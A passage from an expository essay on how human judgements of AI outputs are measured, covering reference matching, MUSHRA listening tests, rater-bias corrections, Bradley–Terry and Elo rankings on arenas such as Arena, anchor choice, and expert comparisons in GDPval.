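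Researchers have used the unit in tests of AI systems, but mostly without asking listeners to match outputs to a reference. Pia's tests included neural codecs, which use neural networks to rebuild speech from as little as 400 bits per second. Listeners rated the codecs and speech with set amounts of MNRU noise on the same scale. To exclude careless raters, Pia dropped online listeners who put three of the noise settings in the wrong order or failed other checks. Only 14 remained, but the average gap between online and laboratory scores fell from 0.57 to 0.23 points. Pia could also have reported each codec's quality as an equivalent amount of noise.

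How much such a figure would mean depends on how the codec distorts speech. For software that removes background noise from calls, *Subjective Evaluation of Noise Suppression Algorithms in Crowdsourcing* (2020) rejected the MNRU because noise suppressors damage speech very differently. The researchers instead degraded their reference speech with a filter that leaves similar damage. This restores the resemblance the Vienna group asked for, but it makes the reference specific to one family of systems.

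The international standard ISO 20462-3 describes a true matching method for pictures, called the quality ruler. In *Scene-and-Process-Dependent Spatial Image Quality Metrics* (2019), 27 observers judged each test image by picking the one of equal quality from 30 ruler images of the same scene. The ruler images differed only in sharpness, so a rater who sees a sharp but grainy picture has to decide how much blur would be equally bad. The ruler is valid only under the viewing conditions it was calibrated for, so the observers sat 60 centimetres from the screen with their heads against a rest. There seems to be no published use of the ruler on AI-generated images.

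Researchers disagree about whether raters should move the control themselves. *PC-JND* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a slider halved the length of the test in a large online study of compressed images. *Image Intrinsic Scale Assessment* (2025) reports that a slider took about 15 seconds per image, compared with an estimated 21 for a series of yes-or-no comparisons, and describes the slider as more precise. Isoranta, Blåsten and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical framework for perception-driven parameter choice in image denoising*, decided against a slider because preparing the images and analysing the answers would be difficult.

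Their pilot study shows the work involved in building a graded series instead. They used a program to smooth noisy photographs by adjustable amounts. For each photograph, they made a series so fine that neighbouring images scored at least 0.990 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity. Participants then judged whether pairs of images from the series were similar. The researchers used these answers to estimate the smallest difference that people notice, and thinned each series to steps of that size. This reduced one photograph's series from 23 versions to 15 and another's from 22 to 8. The number of visible steps depends on the picture, so an evaluator can't use one series for everything.

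### Counting in noticeable differences

The committee behind the JPEG image format has kept the aim of a reproducible unit but dropped the match. Testolina, Jenadeleh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images*, described the method, which has since become an international standard. Raters see two compressed versions of a picture, can check each against the original, and choose the one with more visible damage. They may also answer "not sure". A statistical model places all the versions on a scale of just noticeable differences (JND), where a gap of one JND means that people pick the worse image 75% of the time. For a gap of d,

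P(correct) = Φ(0.6745 × d)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Half a JND gives 63% correct answers, and two JND give 91%. A reader can check such a result by showing people the two images and counting.

At high quality, the flaws in compressed images are so faint that most answers would be guesses. The method therefore exaggerates them in a larger set of comparisons by enlarging the images, doubling each pixel's difference from the original, and alternating the compressed image with the original so that the flaws flicker. This made the flaws measure about twice as large in just noticeable differences (JND). A smaller set of comparisons, which showed the compressed images without exaggeration, provided a curve for converting the results back to the scale of normal viewing. The final scale was about twice as precise as one based on the smaller set's images alone.

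Testolina and colleagues collected about 440,000 answers from online workers on 250 compressed images. An earlier experiment had placed one group of these images at one just noticeable difference (JND) from the original. In the new study, workers correctly picked out these images 75% of the time, as predicted. When the two images were identical, workers tended to answer "right", but this order bias disappeared once the researchers removed unreliable batches of answers.

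A distance in JND is a difference in quality divided by the spread of the raters' errors. This is a weakness of the unit, because careless raters make more errors, which puts the same two images fewer JND apart. Testolina and colleagues kept 615 of 1,166 batches with exaggerated flaws, and a stricter or looser filter would probably have changed the distances. Careless raters make a match less exact, but they don't shift it as long as their errors favor neither direction.

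Researchers have begun to apply the JND scale to AI-based compression. *Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression* (2025) used the method on JPEG AI, a codec built on neural networks, at ten levels of compression per picture. Unlike older codecs, codecs of this kind can invent plausible details that were never in the original.

*JPEG AIC2026* (Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger collection of 9,618 compressed images from 12 codecs, four of them AI-based. The images are spaced in steps of 0.2 JND according to an automatic measure, and people have not yet judged them. The 36 automatic measures tested on the collection gave substantially different results for small differences between images, especially with the AI-based codecs, so human judgements will be hard to replace for such comparisons.

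Raters can check a compressed version against the original, but they can't compare two versions of an AI-generated picture this way, because a picture made from a written prompt has no original.

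## The case for rating scales with fixed anchors

A rating scale needs no original and no series of graded versions, so it works for generated pictures as well as compressed ones. It also takes fewer judgements. Each of Fletcher and Munson's observers made 27 judgements for a single match, while a rater gives a score in one. Comparing every pair of 187 systems would take 17,391 comparisons, but one listener can score a sample from each system in a single sitting.

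Supporters of rating scales know that raw scores depend on each rater's habits and on the other items in the test. They propose to make scores more stable with statistical corrections and fixed anchors, which are examples or descriptions that define points on the scale. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which publishes many of the standards for such tests, takes this view. Its *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015) states that suitable anchors make raters' use of the scale stable.

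### How the other outputs change a score

For a mean opinion score, raters usually judge each item on its own. Zhou and colleagues also describe a difference mean opinion score, for which raters score the undamaged original as well. The evaluator uses the difference between the two scores, so that a dull film clip doesn't lower the rating of the software that compressed it. Pinson (2025), in *Video MOS vs Speech MOS*, points out that three international standards have similar scales but different ways of calculating the mean opinion score. ITU (2016) has a recommendation on the minimum information a reader needs to interpret a mean opinion score.

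Even when scores are calculated the same way, an output's score depends on the other outputs in the test. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) started from an older test of 187 sources of speech, mostly synthesisers. They ran four new tests, each time keeping roughly the better half, until 11 sources remained, five of them recordings of real people. In the original test, no sample from these 11 had received a 1, the lowest score. In the last test, which included only those 11, many samples got a 1, and one system's average was 1.28 points lower than before, although its speech had not changed.

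This tendency to spread answers over the whole scale is called range-equalising bias. It was only partial here, since listeners in the last test still gave high scores more often than low ones. The narrow range also made the test more sensitive, with significant differences between 25 of the 55 possible pairs, compared with 2 in the original test. An evaluator can therefore separate good systems better by leaving out the bad ones, but can't then compare the scores with those from a broader test.

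As technology improves, the range of quality in a typical test shrinks. The speech synthesiser Tacotron 2 scored 4.53 in the paper that introduced it in 2018, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in 2022. Cooper and Yamagishi suspect that range-equalising bias lowered the scores, but warn that the three tests also differed in their listeners, sentences and much else.

To revise the international loudness standard in 2003, Suzuki, Mellert and colleagues reviewed 19 studies in *Precise and Full-range Determination of Two-dimensional Equal Loudness Contours*. They left out one from 1994 in which listeners had sorted tones into loudness categories, because such scales shift easily with the range and spacing of the sounds and with how often each occurs. Matches have a similar weakness, since they drift towards the middle of the range the experimenter offers.

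### How a MUSHRA test works

If listeners stretch the scale to fit whatever they hear, the evaluator can put the same known items in every test. The best-known method of this kind is MUSHRA, short for "multi-stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor". ITU designed it for sound that compression or transmission has clearly damaged. A test has five steps:

1. Listeners train on examples that cover the full range of flaws they will hear.
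2. In each trial, the listener gets a clip of about ten seconds in its original form, labelled as the reference. This is the open reference. The listener also gets up to 12 unlabelled versions of the clip and can switch between them all at will.
3. The unlabelled versions include the outputs of the systems under test and another copy of the original, the hidden reference. They also include two anchors, muffled copies without the frequencies above 3.5 or 7 kilohertz.
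4. The listener scores every unlabelled version from 0 to 100. The scale has five equal bands, from "bad" to "excellent".
5. The evaluator excludes anyone who scores the hidden reference below 90 on more than 15% of the clips. Scoring the 7-kilohertz anchor above 90 that often also leads to exclusion.

A listener who hears nine systems in one trial can compare all 36 pairs directly, which makes small differences easier to notice. The low anchor gives listeners something to put at the bottom of the scale, so they do not have to put a moderately flawed system there.

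Even so, the anchors don't fix the scale firmly enough to make scores comparable between tests, and ITU says not to use them for that. Cooper and Yamagishi cite an experiment in which MUSHRA scores changed with the mix of good and bad samples although the anchors stayed the same. The anchors' own scores can also change. In *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025), a group of listeners, most of whom had never taken a MUSHRA test, scored the 7-kilohertz anchor almost as low as the 3.5-kilohertz one. Changing the training strongly affected another inexperienced group, and the researchers suspect the wording of the standard's instructions.

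An anchor should also have the same kind of flaw as the outputs. *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies* (2025) reports a pilot test of speech codecs that used a muffled anchor. Participants found judging harder with it, because muffling is a different kind of flaw from coding distortion. The Vienna engineers had the same difficulty with their noise references.

Anchors worked better in *MUSHRA-1S* (2025), which tested a version of MUSHRA where listeners rate one system at a time. With a poor-quality anchor, the average scores for three codecs, the anchor and the reference were within 1.4 points of those from a standard MUSHRA test. A fourth codec, Stablecodec, did worse relative to two of the other codecs when listeners rated it alone, and a repeat test gave the same result. So a shared anchor can bring scores from separate tests close together, but perhaps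 not close enough to rank systems of similar quality.

### When the reference may not be the best

A codec can at best return the original recording, so the original belongs at the top of the scale. In a MUSHRA test, listeners therefore judge any difference they detect from the reference. But a speech synthesiser doesn't have to copy a recording of the sentence it reads. It may stress different words from the human speaker and sound just as good, or better.

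Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking MUSHRA*, examined how listeners rate such speech in a MUSHRA test. Each of 492 listeners, all native speakers of Hindi or Tamil, scored five versions of 100 utterances: a human recording, an anchor, and the outputs of the synthesisers FastSpeech 2, StyleTTS 2 and VITS. The resulting dataset, MANGO, contains 246,000 ratings.

The standard test had 213 listeners. Another 199 took a version without the open reference, so the human recording was one of five unlabelled samples. The remaining 80 used detailed score sheets. Separately, 15 listeners in each language compared every synthesiser with the human recording in blind pairs. They scored the difference from −3 to +3, and a positive number in the table means they preferred the synthesiser.

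| Language | Speech | Standard MUSHRA | No open reference | Blind pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Human recording | 84.2 | 76.4 | |
| | VITS | 67.7 | 68.8 | −0.10 |
| | StyleTTS 2 | 66.7 | 68.1 | −0.11 |
| | FastSpeech 2 | 64.2 | 62.0 | −0.66 |
| Tamil | Human recording | 85.2 | 78.7 | |
| | StyleTTS 2 | 71.4 | 76.6 | +0.24 |
| | VITS | 65.7 | 68.5 | −0.57 |
| | FastSpeech 2 | 65.0 | 66.8 | −0.60 |

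In the standard Hindi test, VITS scored 16.5 points below the human recording, but listeners had almost no preference between them in blind pairs. In the standard Tamil test, StyleTTS 2 scored 13.8 points below the human recording, but listeners slightly preferred it in blind pairs. The weaker synthesisers did clearly worse than the human recording in both kinds of test, so only the best ones came close to it in blind pairs.

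Removing the open reference reduced the gap between the human recording and the best synthesiser to 7.6 points in Hindi and about 2 in Tamil. In Hindi, nearly nine-tenths of this change came from lower scores for the human recording. In Tamil, a little over half did, and the rest came from higher scores for StyleTTS 2. The human recording had apparently gained several points because listeners could recognise it as the reference. Varadhan and colleagues use the term reference-matching bias for listeners' tendency to score how closely an output resembles the reference instead of how good it is.

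The same pattern appeared in English with 30 listeners. StyleTTS 2 scored 73.3 in a standard test and the human recording scored 82.6, but listeners preferred StyleTTS 2 by 0.21 in blind paired comparisons.

Varadhan and colleagues' evidence from the Hindi anchor is weaker. The anchor, a degraded copy of the human recording, scored 70.8 in the standard test, more than any synthesiser. They attribute this to reference-matching bias as well, because the copy kept the human speaker's intonation. But the anchor scored 71.8 without an open reference, so listeners may simply have liked it. Its high score also left the Hindi test without a low anchor. The Tamil test had one, deliberately spoiled synthetic speech that scored 20, and the gap between the human recording and the synthesisers was still large.

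MUSHRA's exclusion rule can make the bias worse. Someone who prefers the synthesiser may often score the human recording below 90 and be excluded as careless. When Varadhan and colleagues applied stricter versions of the rule to the Hindi test, the synthesisers' scores fell and the human recording's rose, although the order of the synthesisers stayed the same.

Where AI outputs can surpass the reference, evaluators should leave the reference unlabelled and shouldn't exclude raters for preferring another output. Matching to an adjustable reference needs a similar precaution. If Ines prefers an AI system's summary to the editor's careful one, none of the editor's worse versions will match it, and the editor would have to write a better one to get a match. A blind pair comparison would still record that Ines prefers the AI summary.

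### Anchors made of words and numbers

An essay has no original to compare it with, so evaluators often describe the points of the scale in words. In a rubric for summaries of the bridge article, 5 might mean "accurate, with nothing important missing" and 1 might mean "likely to mislead a reader". Tom and Ines would still have to decide whether the cost of the repairs is important.

Describing the levels of a rating scale doesn't necessarily make raters equally strict. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), three raters scored eight aspects of 209 customer-service calls handled by an AI voice agent. The rubric described levels 1, 3 and 5, and the raters held a calibration meeting beforehand. Even so, one rater's speech clarity scores averaged 3.74 and another's averaged 4.85 for the same calls.

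The raters also ranked the calls differently. For audio clarity, the average correlation between two raters was 0.47 across all the calls, including 57 that the researchers had deliberately damaged. Among the 152 undamaged calls it was just 0.07, because nearly all of them sounded good and the raters had few differences to agree about. Agreement between raters thus depends on the range of outputs in the test, just as the scores do.

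The MANGO study used score sheets with a more detailed rubric. Listeners counted faults such as mispronunciations, odd pauses and skipped words, and rated the liveliness, voice quality and rhythm of the speech. A formula combined the answers into a score from 0 to 100. The spread of the scores was 43% lower than in the standard test in Hindi and 53% lower in Tamil. The sheets also showed where each synthesiser failed. In Hindi, for example, VITS had nearly twice as many sudden changes in energy as StyleTTS 2. But the test took almost twice as long, and in English, where the sheets were combined with an unlabelled reference, the spread did not fall significantly.

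Some of the improvement comes from settling a disagreement between listeners in advance. One listener may mind a mispronounced word more than a flat voice, and another may feel the reverse, but the formula applies the same weights to both listeners' answers. In the earlier model, using the same weights replaces part of each rater's q_i with the researchers' view of quality. Listeners could revise their answers if the total seemed wrong, but did so in only 1.3% of cases. They may have agreed with the formula, or they may have found revising tedious.

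Survey researchers use anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of invented people or situations that every respondent rates in addition to their own situation. In 2004 the political scientist Gary King and colleagues described a survey in which people in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico did. Both groups also rated the same invented citizens, and the Chinese respondents rated these citizens' influence higher. After the researchers adjusted for this difference, Mexico ranked above China.

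An evaluator could ask Ines and Tom to score a few fixed summaries of varying quality, called vignettes, in the same way, and then note which vignettes each rater scored the same as summary A. This is a rough form of matching, so differences in strictness cancel. But it assumes that both raters see the same quality in a vignette, which may be false if its main flaw is something only Tom cares about.

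In magnitude estimation, the evaluator assigns a reference summary a value, say 100, and asks raters to score other summaries in proportion to it. Ines might give A an 80 and give a 130 to a summary she likes better than the reference. The scale has no upper limit, so there is always room to score an output above the reference. In 2018 Jekaterina Novikova, Ondřej Dušek and Verena Rieser used a version of this method to evaluate machine-written sentences and got more consistent ratings than with conventional scales. Their raters also saw competing outputs together, which may explain part of the improvement.

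People don't use numbers in exact proportion to what they perceive, though. Suzuki and colleagues rejected category scales but relied on magnitude estimation to work out how loudness grows. The numbers listeners give in such experiments typically grow as the 0.27 power of a tone's intensity. Suzuki and colleagues split this into two stages: loudness grows as the 0.25 power of intensity, and the numbers grow as the 1.08 power of loudness. The second stage belongs to f_i, the rater's scoring habits, and can vary a great deal between individuals.

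If a rater reports c·q^β for an output of quality q, the logarithm of the report is log c + β·log q. The rater's choice of units, c, therefore shifts the log reports, and the exponent β stretches them. Normalising the log reports can correct both effects.

### Correcting scores after the test

The usual correction is the z-score. If rater i gives output j the score u_ij, then

z_ij = (u_ij − m_i) / s_i

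where m_i is the average of that rater's scores and s_i is their standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose Ines scores three summaries 6, 7 and 8 out of 10, and Tom scores the same three 2, 5 and 8. Her average is 7 and her standard deviation 1, while his are 5 and 3. Both sets of scores become −1, 0 and 1.

This correction works if Ines and Tom have the same opinions and Tom just uses more of the scale. The raw averages are 4, 6 and 8, and Tom's ratings account for three of the four points between the worst summary and the best. After the correction, both raters count equally.

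But Tom may have given a 2 because the first summary would send readers to a closed bridge, while Ines considered all three perfectly usable. The z-scores would still be −1, 0 and 1, because z-scoring removes any difference between the raters in how good they found the summaries overall and how far apart they placed them.

The correction is misleading when raters see different outputs. If Ines gets three strong summaries and Tom three weak ones, her least favourite gets a −1 and his favourite a +1, even if both raters would prefer the one scored −1. Assigning many outputs to each rater at random makes the batches more alike and reduces the problem.

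Video engineers use a model that deals with it more directly. Li, Bampis and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments*, describe each score as

u_ij = ψ_j + Δ_i + v_i·X

Here ψ_j is the true quality of item j, Δ_i is the rater's bias towards high or low scores, v_i is the rater's inconsistency, and X is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A program starts with each item's ordinary average and estimates a rater's bias as the average gap between that rater's scores and these values. The spread of what remains is the rater's inconsistency. The program then recalculates the quality of each item as

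ψ_j = Σ_i [(u_ij − Δ_i) / v_i²] / Σ_i [1 / v_i²]

and repeats the steps until the values settle. A rater with an inconsistency of 0.5 counts four times as much as one with an inconsistency of 1. An older procedure in the television standard removes every score from a rater who strays too far from the others too often, which Li and colleagues consider excessive. ITU's *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023) includes the weighted method, with code for it.

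Raters can score different outputs as long as their batches overlap, because the model estimates each rater's bias from items that others have also scored. If two groups of raters share no items, one group's scores may be higher because its raters are lenient or because its items are better, and there is no way to tell which from the data. Even with full overlap, the model can't detect a bias that everyone shares. Li and colleagues set the average bias to zero, so an output's estimated quality is the score expected from a rater of the panel's average strictness.

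The model also has no term for stretch. In the example, Ines's bias is +1 and Tom's is −1, so her corrected scores are 5, 6 and 7 and his are 3, 6 and 9. The model treats the remaining difference as inconsistency, although both raters were consistent. It would also give less weight to a rater with a steady minority opinion, just as it would to one who clicks at random, so the method suits a panel whose members differ mostly by noise.

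A shared set of anchor items allows for both shift and stretch. Züfle and colleagues recommend using their 32 human-scored conversations in this way for every new automatic judge. The simplest version of their correction turns a judge's score c into

μ_h + (σ_h / σ_m)·(c − μ_m)

where μ_m and σ_m are the average and standard deviation of that judge's scores on the anchor set, and μ_h and σ_h are those of the human scores. This works like a z-score calculated on items that every judge has seen, so the judges can go on to score different conversations.

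The set can be small if the evaluator chooses it well. Eight well-chosen conversations reduced the average distance between the judges' score distributions and the human one from 0.70 to 0.49, while eight random ones reduced it only to 0.64. Human raters could start with a similar set. But if Tom marked the anchor summaries down because they left out costs, the correction would treat that preference as strictness and wrongly raise his scores for every other summary.

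## The case for comparing outputs in pairs

A choice between two summaries doesn't depend on how strict the rater is. Supporters of pair comparison argue that people also choose more reliably than they score, and that an evaluator can compute a scale from their choices afterwards. The stable choices that Chen and colleagues found on Arena are some of the best evidence for greater reliability. But when raters judged repetition in summaries, ranking was no more reliable than scoring.

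### From choices to a scale

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed using people's choices between two items to estimate how far apart the items are. Ines's impression of a summary varies a little each time she reads it. If summaries A and B are almost equally good to her, she will sometimes pick A and sometimes B, but if A is far better, she will almost always pick A. The share of times she picks A therefore shows how far apart the summaries are, relative to how much her impressions vary.

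Thurstone assumed that impressions vary according to a normal distribution. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, write his model as

P(A beats B) = Φ((s_A − s_B) / (σ·√(2(1 − ρ))))

where s_A and s_B are the average impressions, σ is their spread, and ρ is the correlation between the errors in the two impressions. If ρ is the same for every pair, the whole denominator is a constant and can serve as the unit of the scale. The JPEG committee's just noticeable difference is a unit of this kind.

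The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, uses a slightly different curve:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Here the difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, the ratio of wins to losses. A computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Differences in score add, so the odds multiply. If A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, then A should beat C by 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C. Arena needs this property to rank its 427 models, because they form 90,951 pairs and many old models had left the site before the newest ones arrived.

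Leaderboards usually convert the scores to the Elo scale, named after a rating system for chess players, on which 400 points mean tenfold odds:

gap in points = 400 × log₁₀(wins / losses)

Suppose A wins 64% of its comparisons with B. The odds are 0.64 / 0.36, or 1.78, and their base-10 logarithm is 0.25. Multiplying by 400 puts A 100 points ahead. On 22 November 2026, Arena ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points and another Gemini model second with 1,520. The fifteenth model had 1,493. By the same formula, the leader should win only about 51% of comparisons with the second model and 55% with the fifteenth, counting a tie as half a win.

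### How arenas correct the votes

A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on Arena's leaderboard, according to *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). The site shows new and leading models more often than others, then reweights the votes so that this doesn't bias the scores. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) also describes two filters that discard votes. One limits how often very common prompts count, which removes about 10% of votes, and the other targets prompts that try to make a model reveal its name.

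Since March 2026, Arena has also turned a tenth of its ordinary chats, in which a visitor talks to a single model, into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Visitors favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena began counting these votes in May, after adding a term for each bias, estimated from the votes, to the Bradley–Terry model.

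Arena corrects for style in the same way. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style terms to the difference between the two models' scores:

ln(odds that A wins) = s_A − s_B + γ·z

For length, z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. An answer of 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) against one of 20 gives a z of 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives only 0.02. The coefficient γ measures how strongly voters favour longer answers. Similar terms cover headings, lists and bold text, but length had the largest effect. With these corrections, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

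*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had ten AI agents each train a chat model from the same starting point. Visitors to its own arena compared the resulting models with one another and with NVIDIA's model from that starting point. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Without a correction for style, NVIDIA's model scored 1,182 and the best agent-trained model scored 1,161. With the correction, they scored 1,094 and 1,095. The correction also raised the score of the lowest-rated model, which often gave very short answers, by 91 points, but it stayed last.

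Length can reflect content as well as style. A summary of the bridge article that mentions the cost is longer than one that doesn't, and Tom would prefer it because it includes the cost. A correction for length might remove part of that preference. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge that longer answers may also be better, and that existing votes can't separate the two effects. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French arena compar:IA, warns against reading corrected scores as measures of skill alone.

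The size of the correction also varies. When Huang and colleagues held a second round of voting, the coefficient for length rose from 0.17 to 0.39, and the one for bold text fell from 0.22 to about zero. Each estimate came from roughly a thousand votes or fewer, so part of the change may be chance. Arena found that style had different effects on its web search leaderboard, and in August 2025 it stopped applying the correction there by default.

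### When one score per model fails

Bakshi and colleagues used 1.8 million Arena votes to test the assumption that odds multiply. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against common opponents implied only 60.3%. These percentages correspond to gaps of 105 and 73 Elo points.

The same thing happened with other related models. Between versions of one model, the logarithm of the odds was 1.37 times as large as the scores predicted, so a predicted win rate of 70% would be about 76% in practice. The factor was 1.26 for different sizes of one model and 1.12 for other models from the same company. Related models also tied more often. Voters called a tie or found both answers bad in 44% of comparisons between versions, compared with 35% for unrelated models.

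Thurstone's formula could explain this. Two versions of a model write similarly, so a voter who dislikes their style marks both down. The errors are therefore correlated, which raises ρ and shrinks the denominator, so a small real difference decides more votes. If errors are uncorrelated between unrelated models, a factor of 1.37 corresponds to a ρ of 0.47 between versions of the same model.

Correcting for these effects hardly changed the order of the leaderboard. The correction matters more to a developer deciding whether a new version is better than the old one. That developer should compare the two versions directly instead of subtracting their scores. Cyclic preferences, in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, would be a more serious problem, because no set of scores can represent them.

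### The missing unit

Fletcher and Munson's observers also made pair comparisons, but one tone in each pair was a reference at a known level, so the 50% point was a value in decibels.

On Arena, both answers come from models of unknown quality. Adding 500 points to every score would not change any predicted vote, so the zero is arbitrary. Arena at one time fixed Mixtral 8x7B's score at 1,114, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025). Huang and colleagues instead set the average score in their arena to 1,000.

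With a zero of that kind, a model's score depends on its competitors. NVIDIA's model was unchanged between the two rounds of Huang and colleagues' study, but its corrected score fell from 1,094 to 1,054. Between the rounds, the other models had received more training, and the questions and voters had changed. To measure progress, the researchers used NVIDIA's model as a fixed anchor and compared each model's distance from it in the two rounds.

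*3D GameDev Arena* (2026), which ranks AI systems that build computer games, reports each system's expected win rate against an average opponent. This is easier to understand than an Elo score, but it depends just as much on the competitors. A system expected to beat one rival 90% of the time and another 50% of the time scores 70, but its score falls to 50 if the weaker rival is removed.

Win rates also depend on the mix of prompts. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of a model that wins 90% of the time on one prompt and 60% on another. Its overall win rate is 75% if the prompts are equally common, but 82.5% if the first is three times as common as the second. A different mix of voters can also change the scores if their tastes differ. Careless voters pull every win rate towards 50%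 and every score towards the average, a problem that matching largely avoids.

An evaluator could give an arena a physical unit by entering a graded series of references as competitors. If the editor's versions of the bridge summary were entered, the version with the same score as summary A would be its match, and the gaps between the versions would show how many points a summary loses for each missing fact. This would be difficult on Arena because every prompt would need its own series, and visitors make up their own prompts.

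### Comparing every model with a single anchor

Comparing every pair of models takes a lot of work, so some evaluators compare each model with one fixed model, called the anchor. Ranking 22 models then takes 21 pairings instead of 231. The benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval work this way, with a language model as the judge.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how much the choice of anchor matters. They took 22 models' answers to the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard, which include 500 difficult questions on subjects such as software and mathematics and 250 creative writing tasks. The judges were five language models, and no people compared answers. Each judge made 173,250 comparisons, covering every pair of models on every prompt, and these gave an all-pairs ranking. The researchers then used each of the 22 models in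 turn as the anchor and ranked the models using only the comparisons with that anchor.

Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, agreement with the all-pairs ranking ranged from 0.957 for the best anchor, Gemma 3 27B, to 0.818 for the worst, o3. The Gemma ranking ordered about 5 of the 231 pairs differently from the all-pairs ranking, and the o3 ranking about 21.

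The choice of anchor made a bigger difference to agreement with people, measured against Arena's human votes. Agreement ranged from 0.581 with Qwen3 32B as the anchor to 0.324 with o3. This means that roughly 79% of pairs were in the same order as in the human votes with Qwen3 32B, and roughly 66% with o3, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The worst anchor, o3, was also the strongest model in the set. It beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts do not show which of the other models is better, because a prompt separates two models only when they get different results against the anchor. This happened in only 45% of comparisons between two models with o3 as the anchor, and in only 61% with o3 Mini, the most informative anchor. If one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts that separate them, Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that detecting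 the difference reliably would take 1,372 prompts with o3 as the anchor and 1,012 with o3 Mini, both more than the benchmark's 750.

With all five judges, o3 was the worst anchor, whether the researchers compared the ranking it produced with the all-pairs ranking or the human one. Weak anchors gave more mixed results. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weaker models, was nearly as bad as o3 when DeepSeek-V3 was the judge, but better than the average anchor with two of the other judges. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend an anchor of middling strength relative to the models being ranked. For three models or fewer, they recommend comparing all pairs, which takes no more comparisons than using an outside anchor.

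Human judges might produce a larger or smaller effect, but an anchor that always wins is uninformative whoever judges it. On Fletcher and Munson's data sheet, all three observers called the reference louder every time at +6 decibels, and only the lower levels showed how much the observers differed. Several anchors of different strengths would similarly help show how much AI models differ, and adding anchors brought Don-Yehiya and colleagues' rankings closer to the all-pairs ranking.

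### Expert work as the reference

The anchor can also be a person's work. For OpenAI's benchmark GDPval, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations, based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who also did the tasks themselves. Epoch AI explains that an expert in the field then sees the task and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by the model and one by the professional, and either picks the better one or calls a tie. In the first results, from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first of seven models, winning or tying on 47.6% of 220 tasks, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can already do some work tasks*.

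This win-or-tie rate means that graders found the model's work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons and worse in 52.4%. It doesn't show how often the model's work was better, since a model that tied every time would have a rate of 100%. A model with a rate of 50% can also lose more often than it wins. If 20% of comparisons were ties, it would win 30% and lose 50%. Wins and losses are equal only when the win rate plus half the tie rate is 50%, so evaluators should report wins and ties separately.

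GDPval's reference can't be adjusted, so even equal wins and losses would not be a match. Each task comes with one finished piece of human work, and nobody has measured how good that work is. If a more skilled professional had produced it, the same model would have a lower win rate.

The rate is also an average over very different tasks. A model that won on every spreadsheet and lost on every letter could match the professionals overall without matching them on either task. Early results showed some of this unevenness. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reported that models were far behind people on plain text but did better on formats such as PDF and Excel, which made up most of the work. It suggested that neat layout may have swayed the graders.

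If models improve until they beat the professional almost every time, comparing them with the professional's work will no longer tell them apart. An Elo score avoids this limit. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* (2026), a successor to OpenAI's version, gave Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 1,890 in June 2026 and GPT-5.5 a score of 1,769, each with a margin of error of about 30 to 35 points. On the usual scale, a gap of 121 points means that Claude Opus 4.8 should win about two in three comparisons with GPT-5.5. But the gap doesn't show whether either model's work is as good as a professional's, which would require scoring the professional's work on the same scale.

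## The case for averaging over a specified population

On GDPval, experts in each occupation judge the work, while on Arena anyone who visits the site can vote. Both combine many people's judgements into one figure for each model. Supporters of averaging accept that nobody may hold the combined view, but argue that engineers still need one number, because a telephone company can't build a different handset for every customer, and a developer usually releases the same model to everyone. On this view, reporting an average is honest as long as whoever reports it also states who the raters were and under what conditions they judged.

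Fletcher and Munson took this view of loudness. They wrote that engineers mostly need to know how a sound affects "a typical observer" listening under typical conditions. Their eleven observers could only provide an estimate of that person's judgements.

### Whom the loudness standard describes

The current international standard, ISO 226, specifies its population more narrowly. ISO's *Acoustics — Normal equal-loudness-level contours* (2023) gives the levels at which tones of different pitches sound equally loud. On a chart, these levels form curves called equal-loudness contours. The contours apply under six conditions:

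1. The sound travels freely to the listener as a plane wave, without echoes.
2. The source is directly in front of the listener.
3. The sounds are steady pure tones.
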